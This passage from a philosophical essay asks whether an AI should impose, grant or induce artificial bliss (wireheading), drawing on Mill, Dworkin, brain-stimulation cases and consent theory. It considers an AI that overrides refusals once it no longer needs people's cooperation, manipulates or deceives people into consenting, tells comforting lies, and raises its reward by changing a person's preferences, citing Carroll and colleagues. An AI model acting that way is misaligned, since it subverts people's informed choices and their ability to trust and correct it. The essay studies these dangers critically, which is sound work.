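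For the AI, Yudkowsky introduces a measure called distance, which is how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated wish to her as she is now. Fred would see the point about the diamond at once. A wish for permanent bliss that the beekeeper could accept only after years of education, or after changes she can't understand, is much more distant. Yudkowsky thinks that distant wishes should have a good deal of power to stop things but very little power to start them. If our far-off future selves loved cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, that might be a reason to save the cheesecakes that exist but not to fill everybody's life with cheesecake, and forcing bliss on someone looks very much like the latter.

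These safeguards are not firm. Yudkowsky wrote in the same essay that the essay was already obsolete, and he moved the rules about agreement and influence out of the AI's starting design because he feared they would make the design too hard to improve. Another difficulty, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, is that human values may not converge. As they learned more, some people might want bliss more and others less. The answer would also depend on which changes the AI allowed in its extrapolation. If being "more the people we wished we were" included losing a fear of easy pleasure, the beekeeper might agree to the device, but she may value that fear.

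A more basic problem is that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). If you would have sold your house for a certain price last year, nobody may take it today and pay you that price. We do treat an unconscious patient as she would probably wish, but only because we can't ask her, whereas the AI has asked the beekeeper. If it predicts that she would agree if she were better informed, that is a reason to give her the information and ask again.

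### Mill's reasons and a helper that knows better

Mill held that pleasure is the only thing desirable as an end, although he ranked some pleasures above others. He also famously opposed paternalism, and in *On Liberty* (1859) he gives several reasons for leaving competent adults alone.

Mill says that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. But an AI with a good enough model of the beekeeper's brain might predict her moods better than she does. Mill also thinks that when the public interferes in private conduct, it usually does so wrongly, because people mistake their own tastes for the other person's interest. A benevolent AI need not have tastes of its own to impose, but it could still have picked up a mistaken theory of wellbeing from its makers, and the beekeeper would have no way to check.

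Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who has long defended mild forms of paternalism, argues in *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024) that AI could help consumers who lack information or give too little weight to the future, for example by steering them towards a car that costs less to run. He warns that such systems could have biases of their own, and that their designers could exploit the people they claim to help. In most of his examples, the consumer would recognise that the advice serves her own aim, such as saving money when she has overlooked the cost of fuel. The beekeeper, however, disagrees with the AI about the aim itself.

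Milder versions of this disagreement already exist in medicine. Rosalind McDougall, in *Computer knows best?* (2019), discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that ranked cancer treatments for doctors. Ranking treatments by length of survival doesn't account for patients who would accept a shorter life with fewer side effects, and McDougall argues that designers should let patients' values shape the ranking. Melissa McCradden and Roxanne Kirsch (2023) call it "algorithmic paternalism" when clinicians put a system's output ahead of what patients know about themselves. In both papers, the danger is that a system may accurately measure something other than what the patient cares about.

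Mill's other reasons depend less on ignorance. He compares our mental and moral powers to muscles, which improve only with use, and says that someone who lets others choose her plan of life needs no faculty except imitation. This reason keeps some force, because an AI that always chose well for people would leave them worse at choosing. But a hedonist values these powers only for the pleasure they bring, and if the AI can supply all of that pleasure, the person may not miss them. Mill also valued "experiments of living" because they show other people what is worth trying. A very capable AI might find this out without anyone living through the experiment, so this reason is probably weaker when an AI is choosing.

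The strongest remaining reason to require consent is Mill's remark that a person's own way of living her life is best because it is her own, not because it is the best in itself. Even if the AI knew enough to find a life the beekeeper would enjoy ten times as much, that life would not be her choice if the AI imposed it. But Mill's remark is hard to reconcile with the rest of his utilitarianism, and a hedonist can deny that living one's own way has any value beyond how it feels.

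### Equal standing

Some philosophers oppose paternalism for reasons that do not depend on the helper's ignorance. Seana Shiffrin argues in a 2000 article that it is wrong to substitute your judgement for another person's, in a matter that is properly hers to decide, because you think yours is better, even if it is. A financial adviser may know exactly what her client should do with his savings, and he may be about to waste them on a boat. It would still be wrong for her to move the money without his consent, because the decision belongs to him.

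Jonathan Quong gives a related account in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011). He defines paternalism as trying to improve someone's life because one has a low opinion of her ability to manage it well. Quong thinks this is presumptively wrong because it denies her standing as a free and equal person who can form and revise her own idea of a good life.

The beekeeper objects to what the AI does with its low opinion of her judgement, so she can still complain even if that opinion is correct and hardly an insult in itself. Teachers know that some of their former pupils reason badly, but they don't conclude that those pupils should lose the vote. Even if a machine can't deny anyone's equality, because it may not be one of the equals itself, she can direct her complaint at the people who built the AI and switched it on.

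Oddly, an AI that connected her only to increase the total amount of pleasure would not be a paternalist by Quong's definition if it had no opinion about how well she runs her life. It would still disregard her standing, perhaps more thoroughly than a paternalist would, because it would treat her only as somewhere to put pleasure.

A presumption can be overridden, and the gain from the device might be enormous. If the AI could raise the beekeeper's pleasure from 5 units to 50, or to 5,000, someone who accepts only a presumption has to say how large a gain would override it. Perhaps no improvement to a life that is already going well could, and only the need to relieve or prevent a disaster could. That answer depends on treating relief from something terrible differently from an addition to something good, which a strict hedonist has trouble accepting.

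### Why a hedonist might hold back

Hedonists have their own reasons to respect refusals, and the most obvious is that the AI could be wrong about the device. How much this matters depends on how badly the device could fail. On the figures used earlier, the beekeeper would go from 5 units of pleasure to 50. If a failure would leave her with craving and no pleasure, at 0, she stands to gain 45 units or lose 5, and connecting her has the better expected result unless the chance of failure is above 90 per cent. If a failure would instead leave her in a misery that nobody detects, at −1,000, she stands to lose 1,005, and connecting her has the worse expected result if the chance of failure is above about 4.3 per cent (45 divided by 1,050).

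So a hedonistic AI should be very careful about hidden suffering and much less careful about disappointment. It would also have no reason to start with people who refuse, since it could learn from volunteers. Once years of good evidence had lowered the risk, this reason for restraint would be gone.

Connecting someone without consent can also frighten other people. If the AI connects the beekeeper and her 99 neighbours find out, each of them may worry about being next. If each loses half a unit to worry, the town loses 49.5 units, while she gains only 45. But the AI could avoid this loss by connecting all 100 people on the same night, so the argument from fear only counts against connecting people one at a time.

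An AI that overrode refusals would also lose people's trust. Those who knew what it did would hide their symptoms from it and avoid its hospitals, and some would try to shut it down. An AI that depended on their cooperation would therefore have good reason to respect refusals. As it grew more powerful, it would need that cooperation less, so a hedonistic AI might respect refusals for years and then stop.

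These reasons look stronger to the people who build the AI, because they must set its rules before they can tell how good its judgement will be. A system that overrides refusals when it is sure would be catastrophic if it were sure and wrong. The builders may also have doubts about hedonism. If the AI wrongly leaves the beekeeper alone, she misses some bliss, but it can offer her the device again tomorrow. Once wrongly connected, she may never want to leave, and nobody will correct the mistake. A hedonist who accepts these points could sensibly build an AI that never forces pleasure on a competent adult, even though she believes that doing so would sometimes be right.

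### People who cannot answer

None of this settles what the AI should do when there is no refusal to respect. When an adult lacks the capacity to decide, doctors and courts commonly ask what would be in her best interests, which include more than her comfort. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would have influenced her, and whether she is likely to regain capacity. Under the Act, an unwise decision does not by itself show a lack of capacity.

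An infant has no past wishes to consult. Carter reports John Rawls's suggestion that, when a person's settled aims are unknown, others should secure "primary goods" for her, the things she would want whatever else she wanted. Health and education are useful for almost any life the child might choose later. Permanent bliss would give her great pleasure but prevent her from ever choosing a life. Her later approval would count for even less than the beekeeper's, because she would have no earlier wishes to compare it with. A small child in hospital could still be given mild artificial pleasure to get her through a painful procedure, much as she might be given a sedative and shown a cartoon.

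Someone with severe depression may still be competent to refuse treatment, but when depression removes that capacity, the case for acting without consent is strong. Carter includes great fear and depression among the temporary conditions that can justify paternalism. A patient convinced that nothing will ever feel good again is wrong about something that treatment might change. If she recovers and is glad of it, her approval comes from abilities that the treatment restored. Her case is similar to that of the man on the bridge, who approves once he has the information he lacked.

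The purpose of treatment also limits how far it should go. The AI would have a reason to lift her mood until she could weigh her own situation, and then it should ask her before going further. If it continued until she was euphoric, she could lose that ability again.

Dementia is harder, because the patient once had wishes and will not regain the ability to revise them. The best-known dispute about this concerns Margo, a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease. Andrew Firlik, a medical student, described her in 1991. She read mysteries without keeping her place, painted the same picture again and again, and seemed to be one of the happiest people he had ever met.

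In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin asks what doctors should do if Margo had once signed a document refusing life-saving treatment should she develop Alzheimer's disease. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying things, from critical interests, which concern what a person thinks makes her life as a whole worthwhile. Margo can still enjoy her sandwiches, but she can no longer form a view about her whole life. Dworkin concludes that doctors should respect the document, even though she is content, because her earlier view still has authority.

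Rebecca Dresser objected in 1995 that people who sign such documents know very little about what dementia will be like for them. Competent patients can change their minds when they learn more, but Margo no longer can. Dresser also doubts that everyone cares about the shape of their life as much as Dworkin supposes. She would give priority to the present patient and to what that patient can still enjoy and suffer.

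Suppose the beekeeper develops dementia, having once written that nobody should ever connect her to the device. She is calm and spends her mornings at the window. On Dworkin's view the AI should leave her alone, since bliss would serve only her experiential interests and would go against her idea of her own life. Dresser's view gives more support to using the device, though someone who is already content has no pressing need for it. If the beekeeper is terrified every evening and no drug helps, the two views conflict sharply. It would be cruel to let her suffer because of what she wrote, since she was probably thinking of bliss and not of relief from terror. Chwang has a similar worry about a man who once asked to be euthanized if he became mildly senile, and who now is but no longer wants to die. Whether people can deliberately bind themselves against such changes is a question about competent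 people, and it belongs with the discussion of requests.

When the patient has left no instructions, the AI might try to predict what she would have said. Brian Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a language model trained on a patient's own writings could help doctors and relatives make this prediction. Such a model could well be more accurate than a frightened relative. But it would be least reliable about wireheading, because hardly anyone has written or decided anything about it, and a fluent prediction could hide the lack of evidence.

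### Relieving agony and adding bliss

Most people would let the AI stop an unconscious stranger's agony without asking, but would not let it give bliss to a sleeping stranger. This is puzzling for a hedonist, because a rise in wellbeing from −50 to 0 is as large as a rise from 0 to 50.

In a 1999 article on harm and procreation, Shiffrin argues that we may sometimes harm someone without consent to spare him a greater harm, but not just to improve a life that is already all right. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to save him from something worse. Her contrasting case is a rich man who flies over an island and drops gold cubes, each worth millions, as presents for people he can't reach in any other way. One cube breaks a man's arm. The man is probably better off overall, since he can pay for treatment many times over, but Shiffrin thinks the donor wronged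 him and owes him an apology.

A hedonist can attribute the difference to the evidence we usually have. Nearly everyone wants agony to stop, so guessing that a stranger does too is very safe. People disagree about artificial bliss, so a guess would often be wrong. This explains much of the difference but perhaps not all of it. Even if the AI knew that 99 per cent of people on the island would be pleased to have the gold despite a broken arm, it would be strange to start dropping cubes.

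Relief also tends to restore people's ability to decide for themselves. Someone in agony can hardly think about anything else, but when the pain stops she can say what she wants next. Permanent bliss may take that ability away. So when someone is suffering badly and cannot answer, the AI has reason to relieve her suffering before asking, and to choose a method that lets her answer as soon as possible. If the person will never be able to answer, as with a dying infant, the AI has no such reason to stop exactly where the suffering ends, and a method that also produces pleasure would be no cause for regret.

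The distinction does not help the AI with a competent person who refuses relief. A dying woman may turn down morphine because she wants a clear head when her daughter arrives. Although her pain is as bad as anyone's and the AI could end it in a second, it may only tell her so and offer again in an hour.

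## Should the AI grant a request for artificial pleasure?

Doctors have already had to answer a request of this kind. A 33-year-old German man had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a central part of the brain's reward system, to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. When his stimulator needed a new battery, he went to a hospital in Tübingen, where the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts. At each setting, the man rated his wellbeing and his anxiety on a scale from 1 to 10. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the journalist Lone Frank, reports his answers:

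| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

The two men agreed on 3 volts, which would also spare the battery. The next day, before going home, the patient asked for a higher setting. He felt fine, but thought he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, telling him that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that moods need room to rise and fall. The man gave in, but he later stopped coming to his check-ups, and the doctors lost track of him.

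Synofzik and two colleagues published the case in 2012 under the title "How Happy Is Too Happy?" They argued that doctors need not exceed established therapeutic levels just because a patient wants them to, since patients don't decide how to calibrate a pacemaker either. They didn't think raising people's happiness by stimulation was necessarily unethical, but they objected that nobody had shown it to be beneficial, that it could do serious harm, and that the system cost $20,000 and the operation and hospital care another $50,000 to $100,000.

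Frank replies that few patients know how to regulate a heartbeat, while everyone is an expert on their own mood. Frank is half right, because the man knew better than Synofzik how 4 volts felt, but not whether a month at that voltage would make him manic. The cost of surgery hardly mattered in his case, because he already had the implant. An AI with a cheap, well-tested device could not raise any of these objections.

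Other doctors would refuse on principle. Helen Mayberg, who pioneered brain stimulation for depression, says it isn't her job to make people happy. She brings patients "from minus 10 to 0", and the rest is up to them. When a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder begged the psychiatrist Damiaan Denys to keep a setting that made her feel well for once, he switched it off because it had not reduced her compulsions. Pacholczyk argues in *DBS makes you feel good!* that some of the ethical objections to using stimulation to make people feel good are unconvincing.

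Mayberg's principle is also hard to apply. Thomas Schlaepfer, one of Synofzik's co-authors, thinks the central symptom of depression is the inability to feel pleasure. If he is right, giving depressed patients pleasure is treating them. And the principle is about a neurologist's job, so it is little help in deciding what an AI should do if its job is to make people's lives go well.

### Craving, ignorance and no way back

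Suppose a fifty-year-old boatbuilder with two grown-up sons asks the AI for permanent bliss. He is sober, nobody has pressured him, and he has read everything the AI gave him.

If he had already used the device, the AI would have to ask whether craving was behind the request, since people can want stimulation without liking it much. Portenoy's patient spent whole days stimulating herself. According to the case report, which Turchin quotes in his article on wireheading and civilizational decline, she sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time demanded it back soon afterwards. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt would have called her an unwilling addict, someone who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. She seems to have asked for limits because of what she wanted for her life, and to have demanded the stimulator back because she craved it.

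*Wireheading Done Right* claims that people with electrodes feel compelled to stimulate themselves when they are suffering, but can hold off when they already feel good. If so, the risk of compulsive use is highest for people who ask because they are miserable, and they will probably be among the first to ask.

The boatbuilder has never tried the device, so it can't have made him crave it, but he also doesn't know what he is asking for. L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), imagines that you could become a vampire. Your friends who have done it all say it is marvellous, but they also say that no human can understand what it is like, and they now have a vampire's tastes. Paul argues that you cannot make this choice in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and judging how much you would value it, because you can't imagine being a vampire and becoming one may change what you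 value. She thinks the same is true of having a first child.

Bliss is an unusual case because we know from its description that it feels extremely good. A hedonist may think this is all he needs to know. But the boatbuilder also cares about his sons and his boats, and he can't tell how much he would still care about them after a year. Paul suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like. This advice works better for parenthood than for a state in which the boatbuilder might not be curious about anything.

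Her argument makes his request weaker evidence than usual that the device would suit him, but it doesn't make his consent invalid. If consent required knowing what an experience would be like, nobody could agree to lose a leg or donate a kidney. Trying the device would inform him but might also give him the craving, so the AI can't remove both doubts at once.

Both doubts matter more if the bliss is permanent. We let people make other irreversible decisions, including having children and being sterilised, but someone who regrets those can still decide what to do next, while the boatbuilder might never make another decision.

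### Selling oneself into slavery

In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that a free adult's agreement to sell himself as a slave should be void, because freedom can't require that someone be "free not to be free". We leave people's choices alone out of regard for their liberty, but someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act.

If Mill is right, the AI has a reason to refuse the boatbuilder permanent bliss even if it doesn't think the bliss would be bad for him. Joel Feinberg was not persuaded. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he distinguishes respecting a person's right to choose from preserving as many of his future choices as possible. Mill seems to treat these as the same. If a man is sovereign over his own life, as a state is over its territory, then he can give that sovereignty away.

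Feinberg still thought the law could refuse to enforce slavery contracts, because it is hard to be sure that anyone has agreed to one voluntarily and a mistake would be terrible. That reason would be weaker for an AI that could question the boatbuilder for months and detect pressure that a judge would miss.

But a better reason to refuse to make the arrangement irreversible is that irreversibility gives the boatbuilder no extra pleasure. A slave's buyer pays for the assurance that the slave can't leave, but nobody needs that assurance from the boatbuilder. If the AI brought him out for two weeks a year and then asked whether he wanted to go back, he would lose about 4 per cent of his time in bliss and keep the ability to change his mind. The interruptions might be miserable, which would be a real harm, but also a reason to doubt that he was free to say no to going back.

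### Reasons to say yes

Defenders of self-ownership think that each person has the same rights over his body and mind as an owner has over his property. Nozick, who held a strong version of this view, thought that we had good reason not to plug into an experience machine, but also that a free society would let a man sell himself into slavery. So someone can think that the boatbuilder has the right to choose artificial pleasure even if choosing it is a dreadful mistake.

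Feinberg discussed a similar request in his 1971 article "Legal Paternalism". A patient asks a doctor for a pleasurable drug, and the doctor warns that it will harm him. If the patient says it won't, he is mistaken about a medical fact, and the doctor can overrule him. If he says he wants to harm himself, the doctor should suspect that something is wrong. But if he says the pleasure will be worth the harm, he has understood the warning and disagrees with the doctor about what is worth having, so it is much harder to call his choice involuntary.

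Many requests will also be for something much milder than permanent bliss. David Pearce, a British philosopher, argues in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that we should use biotechnology to abolish suffering and then raise everyone's hedonic set point, the average mood people tend to return to after good or bad news. He wants people's moods to keep rising and falling in response to events, but within a range whose lowest points are better than the best moments people have now.

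Suppose the boatbuilder's mood usually varies between −3 and +4. If the AI raised his set point by 10, his mood would vary between 7 and 14. His son's divorce would still lower it and a launch would still raise it, by as much as before, so he would still have reasons to telephone his son and finish the boat.

It is unclear whether a drop from 14 to 7 would motivate him as well as a drop from 4 to −3. There is a little evidence from Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher whose rare genetic variants doctors described in 2019. She feels almost no pain and very little anxiety, yet has worked and raised children. She has also burned herself on the oven and noticed only when she smelled her burning flesh. One person can't establish much, but her life suggests that someone can be cheerful nearly all the time and still love people, though they may need another way to notice injuries.

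*Wireheading Done Right* also argues for lasting happiness that people won't regret, and explains why drugs don't provide it. Their effect weakens with use, and stopping them brings on the opposite mood, such as anxiety after a calming drug or low mood after a stimulant. A stimulant high also reinforces whatever someone happens to be doing, which can lead to tens of hours of gambling. The essay claims that electrodes avoid the weakening and the withdrawal, which is more than the human evidence supports, but says they can narrow people's interests in a similar way. If a device left the boatbuilder energetic and interested only in sanding, an AI that measured his motivation might count it as a success.

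### Reasons to say no

An AI with an objective-list theory would see little harm in Pearce's version, because the boatbuilder would keep his friends and his craft. It would think permanent bliss very bad for him. Adding autonomy to the list would not necessarily change its answer. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. On that view, the AI does nothing for the boatbuilder's autonomy by offering him a worthless life. A hedonist would reply that a life with the best feelings anyone has ever had is not worthless.

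His request may also affect people who depend on him. Mill would not have punished a man just for drinking, but he would have punished one who drank so much that he failed in his duty to support his family. If the boatbuilder's sons were four and six, the AI could feed and teach them while he lay absorbed in pleasure, but they would still have lost their father. This is a good reason to delay, or to offer him a device he could switch off to be with them, but not to refuse him permanently, since the boys will grow up.

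Turchin considers what would happen if a great many people chose artificial pleasure. He thinks societies have coped with earlier addictions because these spread slowly or affected only a small part of the population. Alcohol, for example, has killed huge numbers of people without bringing down a civilization. Cheap and very strong stimulation might spread too fast for laws and habits to adapt. People might stop working, having children and looking after themselves, though he thinks the stimulation is very unlikely to cause human extinction directly.

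If an AI did the work and looked after everyone's health, the main remaining concern would be that too few children would be born. If half of each generation chose permanent bliss before having children, and the other half just replaced themselves, births would fall from 1,000 to 500 in the next generation, then to 250, then to 125. The decline might slow by itself, because the parents would be people who had refused bliss, and they would probably pass on some of their reluctance. Still, a town could empty even if each request were reasonable. The AI might then limit how many people could be in permanent bliss at once. It would have to tell the boatbuilder that the limit was for the sake of others, not for his own good.

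### Declining and preventing

The AI can decline to help the boatbuilder without stopping him from getting help elsewhere. A surgeon may turn down a patient who wants a new nose, but she may not lock him in to keep him away from other surgeons. If the boatbuilder has a right over his own body, it is a right against interference and doesn't by itself entitle him to the AI's services. Raz's view fits this distinction, because he thinks we need not supply worthless options but should not use coercion to stop people from choosing them when the choice harms nobody else.

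So the AI needs much less justification to decline a request for artificial pleasure than to prevent someone from getting it another way. If it thinks permanent bliss would waste the boatbuilder's life, it could reasonably say so and refuse to build the device. To confiscate a device he had built himself, it would need to show that he was incompetent or would seriously harm somebody else.

The distinction weakens when only the AI can provide what he wants. If it controls all the electricity and has the only safe design, declining has almost the same effect as a ban. Synofzik's patient was in a similar position for a day, because he needed a doctor to adjust the stimulator in his chest, but unlike the boatbuilder, he could look for another doctor. An AI without competitors should hold itself to a standard closer to a public authority's and give reasons that the boatbuilder could contest.

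Denys took away a good mood that his patient already had, which falls between declining to provide pleasure and preventing someone from having it. Doctors often have to stop treatments that don't work, but his decision is hard to defend if the patient understood that her compulsions remained and still thought her life was better with the current on.

### A trial and a return

The AI might offer the boatbuilder a trial instead of a flat yes or no. He first waits a month, in case he asked only because he was having a bad week. The AI then switches the device on for three days at a level he has chosen, and switches it off on the agreed date. He goes back to his ordinary life until the after-effects have faded, and only then decides whether to have more. If he says yes, he stops again after a longer period to reconsider.

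Synofzik's patient had gone through a rough version of this. He had experienced stimulation at 4 volts, returned to a roughly normal mood and waited overnight before he asked for more. But he had tried the setting only briefly, and his stimulator was still on when he asked.

Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, propose that doctors ask patients with brain stimulators about their future treatment once with the current on and once with it off. If the answers agree, the doctors can assume that the stimulation didn't affect them. It would be sensible to require the boatbuilder to say yes to continuing both times. If he says yes only while the current is on, the stimulation may be causing his request. If he says yes only while it is off, he apparently looks forward to a state that he doesn't want once he is in it.

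This assumes that he is fit to decide in his ordinary state. Meier and D'Sa warn doctors not to assume this of a patient either with or without stimulation, because stimulation can improve the capacity to decide as well as impair it. In their example, a woman with epilepsy can weigh complex information only while her stimulator is controlling her seizures. Someone who is severely depressed without the device might also be better able to judge his life with a little stimulation, so the AI may have to look for a level that restores his judgement without making him euphoric.

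The return to ordinary life can also be painful enough to determine the boatbuilder's answer. *Wireheading Done Right* says that coming down from a state of feeling "truly alive" can feel like "a sort of death". If he spends the next fortnight in despair, he may say yes only to end it. The AI could lower the current gradually and wait longer, but if his old life never feels tolerable again, he has no ordinary state to return to. Something like this happened to a woman whose tics had improved for 15 weeks after she received a brain stimulator. When her doctors later reduced or stopped the current, the tics fully returned, and she found them harder to live with than before. She said she had felt a new way and didn't want to go back.

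Even if the boatbuilder can return from his trial painlessly, he has to choose from memory, which is a poor record of how good something was. In a 1993 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people kept a hand in for an additional 30 seconds while the water became slightly warmer. Asked which trial they would repeat, most chose the longer one, which involved more pain but ended better. If pleasure works the same way, the AI could change the boatbuilder's answer by changing the last ten minutes of his trial. It should decide on the ending in advance and tell him about this effect, though whether an AI may influence requests at all is a larger question.

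Three days also can't show him what thirty years would be like. He might grow bored, crave the device more while enjoying it less, or lose interest in his sons too gradually to notice. Repeated returns would help detect these changes if somebody compared his answers from year to year, but they wouldn't let him test permanence, because a state he can come back from isn't permanent.

None of these problems is serious for a device that lifts his mood slightly while he keeps working and talking to his family. The AI could grant that request after a short trial, as a doctor might prescribe a mild drug. With permanent bliss, the pleasure undermines the test, so the AI has good reason not to make the bliss permanent, even for someone who has passed every stage.

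### Binding a later self

The boatbuilder might foresee that he won't want to come out after his three days, and ask the AI to bring him out anyway. This is a Ulysses contract, named after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens, and told them to ignore him if he begged to be released. Some people with bipolar disorder sign similar documents asking doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. Gergel and colleagues found in 2021 that 82 per cent of 565 people with the condition in Britain supported the idea, mostly because they knew their thinking became distorted when they were ill.

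Those patients can often say what an episode does to their judgement because they have had one before. The boatbuilder has never been in bliss, so he is partly guessing how it would affect his. But he is only asking the AI to stop supplying it on an agreed date, and he can ask for it again afterwards. If he protests on the third day, the AI can keep its promise without taking away his later choices. Portenoy's patient seems to have wanted an arrangement like this, but her family gave the stimulator back when she demanded it.

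Someone might ask the AI to keep him in bliss forever and ignore any later request to stop. The AI should refuse, because it would be enforcing a slavery contract. If he asks to stop while still in bliss, he is probably not speaking from craving, and has presumably learned something he didn't know when he agreed.

One real case comes close. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease. With his stimulator on he could move, but he was manic, ran up serious debts and could not make competent decisions. When doctors adjusted it, his judgement returned, but he was bedridden, and they could find no setting in between. They asked him to choose while he was competent. He chose the stimulation and life in a psychiatric ward, and they committed him.

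So doctors have let a competent man choose a state in which he would no longer be competent. But he was escaping a severe disability, not giving up a good life. His doctors could also lower the current and ask him again, though he would be unable to move while he answered.

A recovered user might want the opposite contract, one that forbids the AI ever to give her the device again. But people also change their minds for good reasons. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit a large estate and plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document giving the land away and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it. In middle age, he asks her to release him. He is sober and well, and he disagrees with what he believed when he signed. It isn't obvious that his wife should follow his earlier wishes over his current ones.

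A woman who asks for the device back three days after giving it up is much more likely to be craving it than to have reconsidered. If she asks again after five calm years without it, the AI should treat this as a new decision. Her contract would therefore be better with an expiry date, or a long waiting period after any request to cancel it, so that she can resist a craving without binding herself for life.

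## May the AI change what people believe or want so that they agree?

An AI that respects refusals but grants reasonable requests can still give the beekeeper bliss by getting her to ask for it. Whether her request should count depends on how the AI got her to ask.

### Five ways to get a yes

The beekeeper refuses partly because she thinks the device requires brain surgery. The AI can inform her that it doesn't, and that some users have come to dislike it. It would tell her the same things if it hoped she would refuse. If the AI tries to persuade her, it hopes for a particular answer and gives her reasons for it. It might point out that she drinks wine on Fridays and ask why the device is different, and she can reply that wine doesn't make her forget the bees. If she thinks the reasons over and agrees, her consent can still be valid.

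The AI would manipulate her if it waited to make its offer until the evening after her sister's visit, when she felt loneliest, even if everything it said was true. It would deceive her if it claimed that her sister had already connected and was delighted. It could also alter her wishes directly, without saying anything, by running a weak current through her brain at night until she woke up wanting the device.

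Manipulation is the hardest of these to define. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites Sunstein's view that an attempt to change behaviour is manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. This explains what is wrong with choosing a lonely evening. But a warm tone of voice doesn't engage reflection either, and it is usually harmless. Other writers say manipulation is influence the person doesn't notice. Yet if the AI asked the beekeeper about the device every hour for a month, she would notice, and might still give in to get some peace.

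It may be more useful to ask whether the method of persuasion would work just as well for a bad conclusion. Loneliness makes the beekeeper more likely to accept the device, but it would also make her more likely to join a cult. Good reasons are more likely to lead her to good conclusions than to bad ones. A very persuasive AI could fail this test even if she considered every argument carefully. If it could argue her into either answer, her agreement would show which answer the AI had picked, but very little about which was right for her.

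She might also agree in small steps. The AI offers to relieve the pain of a bee sting, then to lift her mood on wet days, then to run a stronger current at weekends. She enjoys each step and consents to the next, and after two years she is in permanent bliss. People come to love opera similarly, so gradual change isn't always suspect. But it becomes a problem if the AI planned the whole sequence without telling her. Her consent to the sting treatment doesn't cover the whole sequence if she would have refused it on the first day.

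An AI can't escape these problems by staying neutral. Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the probabilities are identical. People also come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their earlier preference was weak or uncertain. So the AI will influence an undecided person by how it words the question. It can at least word the question both ways and check whether she gives the same answer.

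### Comforting false beliefs

The AI could leave the beekeeper's brain alone and make her happier by changing what she believes about her life. Suppose she loses four colonies because she treated them for mites too late. If the AI blamed a neighbour's pesticide, she would feel less guilty. But she would probably treat her bees too late again next year, so even a hedonist could object to the lie.

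A hedonist has more trouble objecting to a lie with no bad effects. Suppose the beekeeper's mother died in hospital, frightened and in pain, and only the AI has seen the records. If it tells the beekeeper that her mother died peacefully, she will sleep better and never find out. Desire theory and objective-list theory can still count the lie as bad for the beekeeper, just as they can count the father's false belief that his daughter's bakery is still open as bad for him.

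Some benevolent deception seems right. A woman with advanced dementia asks every evening for her husband, who died ten years ago. If her carer tells her the truth, she grieves as if for the first time, and by the next evening she has forgotten it, so she can't make any use of it. It seems kinder to say that he is out, or better still to ask her how they met. The beekeeper is different because she can remember the truth, eventually come to terms with it, and complain to the hospital.

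The philosopher Sissela Bok argued in *Lying* (1978) that anyone who wants to justify a lie should be able to defend it publicly to reasonable people, including those lied to. An AI that looks after a whole town would have to defend a policy of comforting lies in this way, but such a policy tends to fail once people know about it. Suppose 100 residents have a scan and 90 of the scans are clear. If the AI is honest, those 90 people can stop worrying when it tells them the result. If everyone knows that the AI tells all patients their scans are clear, each patient still has a 10 per cent chance of being ill after hearing the good news, so it comforts nobody. To comfort them, the AI would also have to lie about the policy.

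The AI can often be kind without lying. It could ask the beekeeper how much she wants to know about her mother's death and withhold any details she would rather not hear. But leaving things out can also deceive. The AI would mislead her if it truthfully said that 96 per cent of users are glad they connected, but left out that the device would make people glad of almost anything.

The AI can at least judge beliefs by whether they are true. Mites killed the bees, whatever anyone would like to think. It is much less clear what could make the beekeeper's wish to stay out of the device correct or incorrect, so it is also harder to tell whether an AI has improved a wish or merely replaced it.

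### Scores that the AI can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. AI researchers usually assume that a person has one fixed reward function, which scores anything the AI might do, and they train the AI to earn the highest total. In the paper's model, the person has a reward function R<sub>θ</sub> for each "cognitive state" θ, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world, so the AI can change the function that will score its next action.

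Since θ includes beliefs, the AI could raise its score by lying. As one remedy, Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring every outcome as the person would if her beliefs were correct. The AI would then gain nothing by falsely telling the beekeeper that her sister had connected. Wishes have no equally obvious correction. To focus on wishes, we can assume from here on that she knows all the facts.

In their main example, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. He would hate this beforehand and love it afterwards. The same numbers fit the beekeeper if each step lasts a week. Her present self scores a week of bliss at −100, the self she would become scores it at +100, and we can assume that both score a week of being left alone at 0. After a week of bliss she wants it, and after a week without it she goes back to not wanting it. The scores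 are her judgments of what the AI does, so she could score the first week at −100 even if it felt wonderful.

It seems natural to let whoever she is at the start of each week score that week. Over H weeks of bliss, the total is then

−100 + 100(H − 1).

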